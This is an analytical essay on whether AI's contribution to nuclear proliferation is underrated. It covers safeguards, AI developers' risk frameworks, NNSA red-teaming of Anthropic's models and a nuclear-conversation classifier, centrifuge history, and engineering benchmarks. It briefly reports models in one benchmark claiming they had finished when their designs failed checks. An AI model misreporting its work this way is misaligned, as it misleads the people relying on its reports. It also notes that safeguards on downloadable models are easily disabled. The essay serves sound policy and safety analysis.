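# Is the risk of AI-enabled nuclear proliferation underrated?

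## What would it mean for this risk to be underrated?

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states, or conceivably armed groups, that do not have them. AI systems are now good enough at science and engineering that governments, AI companies and arms control researchers are asking whether they could speed that spread. The common view, called the "usual ranking" here, is that AI adds less to nuclear weapons risk than to biological or chemical weapons risk, mainly because a bomb needs material that is hard to make and closely guarded. Those who doubt this view argue that AI could make uranium plants easier to engineer, help badly run state programmes, and aid secret purchasing and theft. They also argue that the AI industry's demand for electricity is helping to expand nuclear power, which may put more states within reach of a bomb.

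The ranking compares kinds of weapon by uplift, the extra ability an actor gains from AI beyond what existing tools and sources already give, rather than by how dangerous they are. Nine states already hold about 12,200 warheads, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary of its yearbook. The danger from those warheads, and from any use of AI in commanding them, is a separate subject.

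### From a decision to a weapon

A state first decides, usually in secret, to build a bomb. It then has to obtain fissile material (highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium), without which no nuclear weapon can work. Next it has to turn that material into a device that explodes, a step called weaponisation. Finally it needs a means of delivery, such as a missile or an aircraft, and probably more than one weapon. *Why Nations Don't Want Nuclear Weapons* (2026), from the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, observes that a single bomb is unlikely to deter anyone, and that a state still building its first few gives its enemies a reason to attack the factories.

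Getting the material is the main constraint among these stages, and there are two ways to do it. One is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction and is scarce in natural uranium. Modest enrichment produces fuel for power reactors, and the same process taken much further produces material for weapons, so a plant that a government describes as civilian can still alarm neighbouring countries. The other is to make plutonium, which forms in a reactor's fuel as the reactor operates. Reprocessing then separates the plutonium chemically from the used fuel, which is intensely radioactive.

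Both routes require industrial plants, which are hard to hide. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, contrast this with weaponisation, which can take place in small laboratories that outsiders are unlikely to detect. Governments and inspectors have long monitored the production of material because it holds a programme back and makes the programme easier to detect.

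A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, but material alone is not enough, as Iran illustrates. Before the Israeli and US air strikes of June 2025, Iran had enriched uranium well beyond the level that power reactors use. Yet inspectors' reports indicate that it has no viable weapon design, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). US estimates of Iran's progress accordingly treat producing material and weaponisation as separate tasks, though the two can proceed at the same time.

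Some of what a programme lacks at either stage is tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. A team with a correct manual may still fail to make a machine run. One of the main disagreements in the literature is whether AI can substitute for this skill. A related possibility involves additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, which builds parts layer by layer from a digital file. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency that draws on a survey of weapons experts, treat these machines as a possible link between software and the physical world. On their account, AI might matter less for what it tells people than for the equipment it helps to run.

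Nuclear latency is how close a state without nuclear weapons is to being able to build them. Breakout is the state's move from latency to making a weapon, openly or in secret. In the debate over Iran, "breakout" often refers more narrowly to the time needed to produce enough material for one weapon. The Congressional Research Service warns that this time is not an accurate measure of what Iran can do. It assumes that Iran would use its declared plants, whereas US officials long thought Iran more likely to use secret ones.

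States also differ in how they approach the threshold. Allison and Herzog describe three strategies, using terms from the political scientist Vipin Narang. A state may hedge by building up civilian capability while putting off the decision whether to build a weapon, hide by pursuing the weapon in secret, or sprint by racing for it openly. A state can also change strategies. For example, a state that is hedging may start to hide if it comes to think it would escape notice.

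### Inspections, licences and restraint

Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA likens the core of this work to a bank audit. An inspector compares a plant's books with the state's reports, then checks that the material is there. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. Inspectors also wipe surfaces to collect dust, since traces of nuclear material can reveal undeclared work. The agency has a little over 275 inspectors for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations.

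This system was at first much better at checking what states had declared than at finding what they had not. The discovery in 1991 of a large secret programme in Iraq, most of which inspectors had missed, led to the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access in states that accept it. According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol. Safeguards cannot stop a state by force, and without access inspectors cannot even confirm that nuclear material is accounted for. According to an IAEA (2026) report on Iran, the agency told the country in January 2026 that it could not conclude that no material had been diverted unless Iran provided declarations and the agency could verify them.

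Export controls restrict equipment. National and multilateral rules require a licence to sell goods useful for nuclear weapons, including many that also have ordinary industrial uses. A state that cannot buy a controlled machine must make it, do without it or buy it under a false description. Smugglers have defeated the rules before; the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology abroad for years. Even so, the rules slow a programme down, and each attempt to evade them could be detected.

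The record of these arrangements is better than people once expected. According to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2025), President Kennedy predicted in the 1960s that about 25 countries would have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Five of them (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) had exploded a device before 1967, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, recognises them as nuclear-weapon states. The treaty's other members accept safeguards and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel built theirs outside the treaty. North Korea is the only country to have built them in violation of it, according to the Arms Control Association's *In 2026, a Growing Risk of Nuclear Proliferation* (2026).

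Technical difficulty only partly explains why so few states have nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced NPT members that know how to carry out every step of making nuclear fuel but have not built a weapon. According to a 2026 essay for the Foreign Policy Association, nuclear expertise is widespread, the technology is relatively cheap, and treaties and institutions have held back mass acquisition. That may understate how hard the engineering is for weak states, but rich industrial countries do seem to abstain mostly by choice. A Belfer Center task force notes that US promises to defend allies have helped keep that choice attractive, but those promises now look less certain. The NPT is also under strain. SIPRI reports that its 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed final document.

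### States and armed groups

A state with enough money, engineers and time can produce its own fissile material, but a terrorist group almost certainly cannot and would have to steal it or buy stolen material. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, think that no such group could probably build a modern weapon, but that one might be able to build a crude device, given the information already public. They conclude that the main bottleneck for such a group is access to fissile material.

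AI would therefore have to help the two kinds of actor in quite different ways. For a state that already has several thousand engineers and a procurement office, it might speed up engineering, improve the running of the programme or help conceal purchases and plants. A group would mainly need help getting past the guards, locks and alarms around material that a state has already made. An assessment limited to whether a chatbot could teach an amateur to build a bomb leaves out most of the first case and much of the second.

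### Four claims in one word

The risk could be underrated in any of four senses. It could be higher than most analysts think, or rising faster than they think. The subject could be getting too little research and policy attention. Or AI's contribution to nuclear proliferation could deserve to rank at least as high as its contribution to biological or chemical weapons.

An example shows how much these can differ. Suppose someone could measure the harm AI is likely to add, chance multiplied by severity, on a common scale. Nobody can, so the figures below are invented.

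| | Nuclear | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Harm analysts believe AI adds today | 1 | 40 |
| Harm AI really adds today | 4 | 40 |
| Harm analysts expect in five years | 1 | 50 |
| Harm AI will really add in five years | 8 | 50 |
| Researchers on the problem, out of 100 | 2 | 98 |

In this world, the nuclear risk is four times what analysts believe, and it will double in five years, while they expect it to stay flat. Two in a hundred researchers study it, but nine would if researchers were divided in proportion to today's harm. The claims about level, growth and neglect are all true and worth making. The claim about rank is false by a wide margin, because biological harm is ten times larger today and will still be about six times larger in five years. Nuclear risk could also overtake chemical risk without coming near biological risk, so its rank depends on two separate comparisons.

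Most writers on the subject argue that the risk is neglected or that it is growing. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, He and Degtyarev (2023) call AI's dual use in producing nuclear material "widely neglected". Allison and Herzog make both claims, describing an "overlooked but intensifying" race between tools that help proliferators and tools that expose them. They model how soon detection might fall behind, assuming that it starts ahead and not that the danger is already large. Case Lackner and Kara find that AI developers discuss nuclear weapons less than biological or chemical ones, and suggest that the need for specialist knowledge and secret information has discouraged people. Few argue that nuclear risks should come first. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, urges more work on the problem but holds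 that physical barriers and mature security make the nuclear field safer from AI than biosecurity or cybersecurity.

Whether this risk is neglected depends on what one counts. Nuclear weapons in general have a treaty, an inspectorate and decades of scholarship, but there has been little study of how AI might help someone acquire them. Allison and Herzog point out that most academic work on AI and nuclear weapons concerns command systems, stability and escalation instead. This gap has begun to close, since the Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation spent part of 2025 bringing AI developers and nuclear security experts together.

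### Four tests

Anyone arguing that the risk is underrated has to answer four questions. The first is whether AI lowers a binding barrier, meaning one whose removal would let an actor get further. Better advice on weapon design does little for a group with no nuclear material, and faster centrifuge engineering does nothing for a government that doesn't want a bomb. The Frontier Model Forum applies this reasoning to terrorism, suggesting that because material is scarcer than knowledge, effort may be better directed at testing the security of nuclear sites than at testing AI models. For a state, the binding barrier could be engineering, management, procurement or the fear of discovery, and it will vary between states.

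The risk depends partly on how much AI adds to existing tools. Governments already have engineers, libraries and commercial software, and some have used machine learning for a decade or more. Bajema and Zarka title their nuclear findings "Efficiency, Not Accessibility", which suggests that AI speeds up work for those already capable but does little to help newcomers. Several experts whom Case Lackner and Kara consulted doubted that the latest models add much that is new for sifting large amounts of data. That doubt applies to the models of 2025, however, and Case Lackner and Kara acknowledge that later ones may bring new risks.

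Inspectors and intelligence agencies can use AI to analyze satellite images and trade records, which may offset what proliferators gain from it, though the two sides may benefit at different speeds. Bajema and Zarka stress that greater capability does not by itself lead anyone to build a weapon, and that policy can still influence motives. This point should not be given too much weight, since many observers now see the motives for abstaining weakening.

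The last question is whether the argument would change the risk's ranking or only how much attention it deserves. A change in ranking is by far the hardest to establish, because general-purpose AI does not improve in one field at a time. A model that improves at engineering will probably improve at biology too, and if AI raises both risks by the same proportion, their order stays the same. To move nuclear proliferation up the list, an argument has to show that AI helps more with building a nuclear weapon than with making a pathogen or a poison, by enough to close whatever gap there is now.

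## Why do most assessments rank nuclear risk below biological and chemical risk?

People who rank nuclear proliferation low among AI risks usually argue that good advice gets someone less far toward a nuclear weapon than toward a biological or chemical one, not that AI models are bad at nuclear physics. Their reasons are that fissile material is scarcer than knowledge, producing it requires large plants that other countries can see, physical security and treaties are well established, and the basic science has been public for decades. These points are broadly true, but they apply much better to terrorist groups than to governments, and they separate nuclear weapons more clearly from biological weapons than from chemical ones.

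### The case for the usual ranking

As the Frontier Model Forum argues, a lack of nuclear material limits terrorist groups more than a lack of knowledge does. For biological weapons, the reverse is closer to the truth. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, describes scarce human expertise as the primary barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. AI models supply expertise, so a good enough model could remove the main obstacle to making a new pathogen, but a terrorist group building a nuclear bomb would still need the material.

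The claim that fissile material matters more than knowledge is close to decisive for a terrorist group, but it leaves open how much AI could help a state. A government makes its own material, and getting a plant to work is largely an engineering problem. If a state is short of material, that is partly because it lacks the knowledge to produce it.

Nuclear risk also ranks lower because building a nuclear weapon is a much larger undertaking than making a biological or chemical one. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) recounts how the former UN weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande brought a small sealed container to a 2023 briefing for US officials beside the White House. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly. Casagrande said an AI chatbot had provided the recipe. Nobody could give a similar demonstration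 for a nuclear weapon, because producing fissile material takes large plants, which may attract an intelligence agency's attention years before there is a weapon.

Those years give other governments time to negotiate, impose sanctions or attack. Warning time is one of the factors Anthropic weighs when it chooses which dangers to focus on. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains that prevention matters more for threats that give little early warning. By that reasoning, a slow and conspicuous danger gets less priority as long as it stays conspicuous, but AI could make it easier or harder to detect.

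The Frontier Model Forum puts the most emphasis on protection. In January 2026 it judged that the nuclear field "benefits from inherent physical barriers and mature security frameworks" that biosecurity and cybersecurity lack. Operators surround sensitive material with several independent layers of security and apply the strictest measures to material usable in a weapon. Biology has no security system as uniform, partly because pathogens occur in nature and thousands of ordinary laboratories work with them.

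That judgement is sound about the security of civilian materials and facilities, and so about theft and sabotage. It does not apply to a government that decides to build a bomb, because such a government commands the guards. Treaties and safeguards restrain states instead, and here too nuclear weapons differ sharply from biological weapons, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate.

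The treaty that bans chemical weapons does have inspectors, so ranking nuclear risk below chemical risk must rest mainly on chemical weapons being more accessible. They require no rare isotopes. No armed group has made a nuclear weapon, but the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

But a nuclear explosion could kill far more people than a chemical attack, so ranking nuclear risk below chemical risk depends on how small AI's effect on the nuclear side is. Suppose, for illustration, that a chemical attack kills 100 people and a nuclear explosion in a city kills 100,000. If AI made the chemical attack more likely by one percentage point, it would need to make the nuclear explosion more likely by only a thousandth of a point to add the same expected harm. On these figures, nuclear risk ranks lower only if AI's effect on the chance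 of a nuclear explosion is less than a thousandth of its effect on the chance of a chemical attack. That may well be right for terrorist groups, but it is harder to say for states, because a state that builds a weapon may never use it. Ranking nuclear risk below biological risk is easier to defend, since a pandemic could kill as many people as a nuclear attack or more.

The remaining premise is that AI adds little to existing sources. Case Lackner and Kara think public information might already be enough to build a crude device, which implies that a chatbot repeating this information provides little uplift. The Frontier Model Forum also finds that knowledge that is dangerous by itself is harder to single out in the nuclear field than in biology or chemistry. OpenAI reaches a similar conclusion for the opposite reason, arguing in its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* that creating a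 working nuclear weapon takes a great deal of information and expertise, and that this knowledge is classified.

Two arguments for the usual ranking are that AI adds little because knowledge of nuclear weapons is already public, and that it adds little because the knowledge is secret and no model has read it. These arguments are consistent only if the basic principles are public and the detailed engineering is secret. In that case, a model that only recalls public text offers nothing new at either level, but a model that can do original engineering may work out things that nobody has published. Progress in AI could therefore weaken this part of the case more than any other, whereas the need for fissile material will remain however good the models become.

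### How AI developers treat nuclear risk

Official assessments mostly convey the usual ranking by omitting nuclear risk. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of independent experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a section on biological and chemical weapons but none on nuclear weapons. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites a safety report from the same year with a similar emphasis. That report found that several leading developers had recently restricted their models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop chemical or biological weapons.

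OpenAI ranks these risks most explicitly. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes biological and chemical capability a "Tracked Category", one of three areas on which the company concentrates its work on severe harm. Nuclear and radiological capability is only a "Research Category". (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, Research Categories could pose risks of severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking, and the company is still developing threat models and tests for them.

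OpenAI wrote the later *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to meet new laws in California and the European Union, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach. The newer framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, but OpenAI says in it that its safeguards mainly address biological and chemical threats, and that it prioritises biological tests because biological threats could be more severe. The framework grades models in three tiers. A model reaches the second tier if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It reaches the third if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat (OpenAI's example is a biological agent), or if it can carry out the full production cycle for a biological threat without human intervention. A model that greatly speeded up a state's enrichment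 programme would not clearly fit either description.

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold to its policy for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. In version 3.4, in effect since July, the thresholds for weapons of mass destruction now cover only chemical and biological weapons. One applies to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make known weapons. The other applies to models that could stand in for a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, on a well-funded team trying to create a new weapon.

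Nuclear weapons could still come under a much broader threshold in the same policy. That threshold covers AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security. Anthropic's examples include energy and weapons development, and a state nuclear programme is this kind of work. But for now, the company applies the threshold only to research on AI itself.

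Anthropic argues for a short list because it expects deep work on a few dangers to produce better safeguards than thin work on many. It looks for dangers that combine high damage with high likelihood, and in which AI plays a clear role beyond that of other technologies. It gives less weight to attacks that have historically been rare or less damaging, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. Nuclear terrorism has never happened, so it ranks low on the historical criterion. State proliferation ranks much higher, since nine countries have nuclear weapons and others have tried to get them. The criteria could therefore give different answers for terrorism and state proliferation, and a single "nuclear" entry would hide the difference.

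Nuclear risk was still not among Anthropic's top priorities by the summer. The company's August 2026 risk report examined misaligned AI systems, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on the forum LessWrong. However, Anthropic's *Compliance framework SB53*, which describes how the company meets California's AI transparency law, includes radiological and nuclear threats in a longer list of those it assesses and mitigates.

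Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) sets a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it doesn't rank their risks. The joint threshold also doesn't show outsiders how much testing goes to each kind of weapon.

The agreement between OpenAI, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum is weaker evidence than three independent assessments would be, because the Forum is the companies' own industry body and OpenAI names it among the groups whose feedback informs its risk assessments. All three also started from much the same threat scenario, in which one person or a small group uses a public chatbot. Hersman and Nelson argue that a fixation on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves threats from states and organised groups "dangerously under-examined". Their main concern is chemical and explosive weapons, but the criticism applies more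 strongly to nuclear weapons, which a lone individual is least able to build.

### Nuclear tests and the classifier

Developers have published very little on what their models can do in the nuclear field. OpenAI released some results in early 2025, including in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for its deep research agent. It warned that its tests used no classified information, so it could not assess certain steps in developing a weapon. Anthropic leaves the testing to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that it does not publish the results and that the agency gives it only high-level metrics and guidance.

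The two organisations have published more about a safeguard that came out of this work. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the NNSA spent a year red-teaming Anthropic's models, probing them for dangerous behaviour as an adversary might. From this it drew up a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear weapons may be concerning. Anthropic used the agency's material to build a classifier that sorts nuclear conversations into benign and concerning ones. This is hard because a student's question about reactors can resemble one from someone with worse intentions.

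The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts instead of real conversations. They used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the NNSA confirmed whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. Anthropic reports in *Nuclear safeguards for AI* that the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right.

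Those numbers are good, but they come from a small and unusual sample. If every error was a missed query, a miss rate of 5.2% and an overall error rate of 3.8% imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning. A set of 300 would then contain only about 80 harmless prompts, and finding no false alarms among 80 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%. In ordinary use, almost all nuclear conversations are harmless, and a false alarm rate of 1% would produce 10,000 wrong flags per million harmless conversations. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the company has since run the classifier on real traffic, and that early data suggest it works well there too. Anthropic also planned to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

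The more important limitation for the ranking is that these figures measure how well a filter recognises a worrying question, not how much an unfiltered model could help the person asking it. The project does show that a leading developer and the responsible government agency took the risk seriously enough to spend more than a year on it.

Evidence of real misuse points toward biology. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, which include biological misuse and conventional weapons development but not nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on both nuclear and biological threats, welcomed the report in *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* for documenting actual attempts rather than hypothetical dangers, and the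 attempts discussed in the commentary are biological.

This gives the usual ranking some support. People have tried to use Claude for risky biology, and if anyone has tried to use it for nuclear weapons, Anthropic either did not notice or did not include the case. This evidence is much weaker for states. A government with a secret programme has good reason to avoid sending its questions to an American company's servers and to run a downloadable model on its own computers instead. Nobody outside would see the requests, and as Case Lackner and Kara point out, a malicious user can easily disable the safeguards on such a model.

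### Secrecy and measurement

Some critics of the usual ranking argue that it partly reflects what researchers can measure. A company can test a model's biology capabilities by hiring biologists and using the published literature, but much of the information needed to check a model's nuclear answers is secret. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that without realistic information about threats and vulnerabilities, its member developers find it hard to trace possible paths to harm, design good tests or decide how much risk should trigger a response.

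The companies' own criteria support this objection. OpenAI requires a risk to meet five conditions before it becomes a Tracked Category, including that it be measurable. It also holds that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A nuclear risk could therefore fail to qualify however large it was. Anthropic gives a related reason for applying its broad research threshold only to AI research, which it considers easier to assess than other fields.

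Failure to rule out a danger also leads to action in biology, but need not on the nuclear side. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections as a precaution, because its tests could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop CBRN weapons. It focused first on biological weapons because of their potential consequences. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not show that they had not. Neither company's main voluntary framework now has a separate nuclear threshold that would trigger a similar response.

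Secrecy has also affected the choice of research topics. In their joint workshops, the Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation avoided classified weapons information by concentrating on the security of nuclear sites, which experts can discuss more freely. That was sensible, but it left state programmes out of the main recent exchange between AI developers and nuclear specialists. Secrecy could also explain Case Lackner and Kara's finding that AI developers discuss nuclear weapons less than biological or chemical ones. A simpler explanation may be that developers looked at the physical barriers and reasonably decided to spend their time elsewhere.

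One good reply to the objection is that governments can run the tests that companies cannot, and the NNSA has done so. The officials best qualified to judge have examined at least one leading company's models using classified knowledge, so more testing has been done than the published record alone suggests. But outsiders cannot learn what those officials found. *Converging Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists report on AI and global security, recommends that governments be able to evaluate claims about AI capabilities without relying entirely on companies' assurances. In the nuclear case, the public must also rely on a government that does not publish its findings.

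The other reply is that missing evidence does not show that a risk is high. If the NNSA would keep its results secret whether they were alarming or reassuring, its silence should not change anyone's estimate. Analysts then have to rely on what they already knew, mainly that fissile material is scarce and hard to make, which can be established without testing an AI model. The measurement objection is therefore a reason to hold the usual ranking less confidently, but not to reverse it.

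Hersman and Nelson describe a deeper version of the problem, in which no one has all the relevant information. Companies lack governments' intelligence on states and armed groups, while governments do not fully understand what the models can do and do not see the companies' data on suspicious users. Hersman and Nelson suspect that developers' lack of access to classified data is one reason some have retreated from earlier safety commitments. They propose partnerships in which staff from both sides with security clearances work together, much as the NNSA and Anthropic did on a small scale.

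In April 2026, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies tried to bring the two sides together more broadly. It gathered more than 100 experts, including people from universities, national laboratories, governments and the AI industry, at the Asilomar Conference Grounds in California to discuss how AI may affect nuclear and biological weapons. The meeting produced seven principles and began the Asilomar Process, which is meant to develop practical safeguards. Herzog and colleagues argue that AI companies may be the first to notice a new capability, but that weapons specialists have to judge whether it creates a concrete danger. They want a standing forum where the two groups can decide together which capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits.

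The Asilomar meeting unusually considered nuclear and biological weapons together, without ranking them as equal AI risks. Herzog and colleagues write that AI will affect the two in different ways, and their nuclear concerns include preventing nuclear war as well as proliferation. They think the two fields share a governance problem, because AI models are developing much faster than the institutions responsible for preventing disaster.

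Secrecy also explains only part of the gap in research. It makes it hard to test whether a model could help design a weapon, because the correct answers are classified. But much of the work in a state programme is more ordinary, such as diagnosing faulty machinery, keeping a large project on schedule and finding suppliers. Researchers can measure how much AI helps with such work in civilian industry without using classified information. If few of them have asked what the results would mean for a nuclear programme, secrecy is not the main reason.

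## Could AI make uranium enrichment easier to engineer?

AI could make uranium enrichment easier to engineer, but it seems to speed up the design of machines much more than their construction, and many states that could build a bomb never needed the help. The argument that AI should lower the barrier rests on three claims, each partly true: producing highly enriched uranium is the hardest stage for many states that want a bomb, most of the difficulty is engineering because the basic science has been public for decades, and AI is getting better at engineering and simulation.

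### From narrow tools to general models

Uranium today is usually enriched in gas centrifuges, which spin it in gaseous form to separate its isotopes. A plant needs many centrifuges, and they have to run reliably. Other industries face similar problems with their machinery, so in *AI and atoms*, He and Degtyarev (2023) surveyed the AI tools that civilian companies were using and asked which ones could help produce nuclear material.

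He and Degtyarev sorted the tools into three kinds. Anomaly detection learns what a machine's normal readings look like and raises an alarm before the machine breaks down. Automated optimisation searches possible designs or settings for a better combination. Automated discovery looks for solutions that people have not found, as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold did when it predicted the structures of proteins. They thought discovery had the most potential but acknowledged that it was at an early stage in the nuclear sciences, with few applications ready to use.

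Anomaly detection and optimisation were closer to use, provided the user had data from the machines in question. This weakens the case for worrying about newcomers, because a state trying to build its first plant has almost no such data, while a state with a working plant has a long record of readings. These tools would mostly help existing operators run their plants better. Bajema and Zarka also see data as central, and think today's AI can directly affect only the parts of weapons development that have been turned into data or automated.

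Two years after He and Degtyarev, Allison and Herzog put forward a version of the argument that depends less on plant data. Companies build specialised AI to meet market demand, so if no industry wants a tool for some nuclear task, probably nobody will build it. Large language models are different because their developers sell one product to programmers, chemists and engineers, and improve its mathematics and scientific reasoning to win more customers. Any ability that carries over to the nuclear fuel cycle is a by-product, so it can emerge without demand for a nuclear tool.

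This is an advance on the 2023 argument. A general model can apply textbook knowledge and some reasoning to a machine it has never encountered, though someone still has to tell it how the machine is behaving. Allison and Herzog add that engineers can increasingly use simulation for work that once required full-scale tests. But when they model the spread of these technologies, they cap the proliferators' gains because they think physics and the flow of material would constrain even a superintelligent designer.

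### How hard enrichment was before AI

Kemp (2014) disputed the claim that enrichment is the hardest stage. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, he argued that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge, developed in the 1960s, without foreign help. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the US State Department, based this on the history of centrifuge development in some twenty countries and on once-secret American and British government studies. His team also interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said that the technological barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing tools came to exceed what a centrifuge requires.

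If that is right, the barrier that AI might lower stopped holding back most industrial countries decades ago. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, and many of them, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a nuclear weapon.

One of Kemp's comparisons, reported by Montgomery in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, gives a rough idea of how much time is at stake. Countries that developed simple centrifuges by themselves took about two years on average, whereas the design that Pakistan eventually used took six, even though A. Q. Khan had stolen plans for it from the European enrichment company Urenco. Urenco had already abandoned that design, and the plans were incomplete and inaccurate and did not explain the designers' choices. The machine was also more complicated than the one Pakistan had been working on, and changing course caused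 further delay.

This history supports two sceptical arguments. First, if states without modern AI could develop a centrifuge in two years, AI can save a capable state at most two years at this stage, and probably much less. Second, more information does not always speed up progress. Pakistan had stolen blueprints and still took three times as long as the average simple programme. An inexperienced team that asked an AI model for the most advanced design might repeat Pakistan's mistake.

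But the same history can support the opposite view. Pakistan's extra four years were partly due to a poor choice and errors that were hard to diagnose, and an expert adviser might have prevented some of the delay. A good enough model could help a team recognise that its documents were incomplete, or that a design was too ambitious for the country's industry. In that case AI would be more useful for its judgement than for its information, and could save a weak programme years.

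We can't tell from this comparison which effect would be larger, because it sets a single programme against an average of others, and the countries differed in more than where their designs came from. It also covers only the time taken to develop a machine, which is part of the time needed to produce material. As an illustration with invented figures, if building and running a plant takes six years in every country, a capable state that needs two years for design would take eight years, and AI that halved its design time would cut this to seven. A weaker state that needs six years for design would take twelve, and AI that cut its design time to two years would reduce this to eight. The weaker state would save four years and the capable state one, but both would still need six years even if design took no time.

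So the room for improvement is mostly in weaker states. Kemp expected them to be a small subset of future proliferators, and named Libya and possibly Iraq as past examples. They struggled mainly with running a research programme at all, which better engineering advice would not necessarily fix. But Kemp noted that technical obstacles make such weaknesses worse, so easier engineering might still help these states indirectly.

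Montgomery is also sceptical about emerging technologies, but for nearly the opposite reason. Kemp thinks the basic technology has become easy, while Montgomery stresses how hard it remains for a state to absorb technology developed elsewhere. Complicated equipment leads to mistakes that are hard to trace, and much of the skill needed to use it is tacit. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is already so common that most states will have people who know how to use it. They compare this with Ukraine, where drone-racing enthusiasts became the core of the military's drone operations. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the racers already knew how to fly drones, whereas using a chatbot every day at the office doesn't teach anyone about centrifuges.

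### AI and physical engineering in 2026

The evidence on what AI can do with machinery has improved a lot since that exchange. It helps distinguish what AI can calculate from what it can help people build, though none of it comes from nuclear work.

*Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, could design the parts for mechanisms such as clamps, alarm clocks and coin sorters from plain requests. A physics simulation checked whether each mechanism did its job. With one attempt of up to three hours per task, the four models together solved 34 of 46 tasks. Fable 5.1, the strongest, solved five of the 15 most complex tasks. All four models were weakest on tasks that depended on how parts touch, slide, lock and release.

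Feedback from the simulation helped a lot. GPT-6 Astra solved 22 tasks when it received structured tests and detailed reports of failures, compared with 8 under a simpler arrangement. Grok 4.6 solved 36 when it had up to eight attempts and could consult the records of earlier ones, more than all four models together solved with one attempt each. These mechanisms are far simpler than industrial machinery, and nearly all of them existed only in simulation. Even so, models that can test and revise a working design are much more useful to an engineer than models that only answer questions.

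AI models do worse with the software that professional engineers use. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on tasks drawn from real engineering work, using 26 commercial and open programs. The best model scored 44.7 out of 100. On tasks that required passing work between several programs, only 3.6% of attempts succeeded. Gao and colleagues used somewhat older models than Zhang and colleagues, so these scores probably understate what the best models can do now. How the models failed may matter more than their scores. In most failed attempts, the model either ran out of turns or reported that it had finished although its design did not pass the checks. An experienced team would probably notice the second kind of failure, but a team relying on AI because it lacked experience might not.

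Agents have also succeeded on real hardware when they could check each step. *Toward Agentic AI for the 6G Physical Layer* (2026) describes a general-purpose agent, running on Claude Fable 5, that wrote low-level programs for a communications chip without task-specific training. The paper attributes this success more to the equipment around the model than to the model itself. The agent could use a simulator to check whether each program worked, and a test on the chip took seconds. It also kept notes on its measurements, and two of the 61 entries contradicted the chip's manual.

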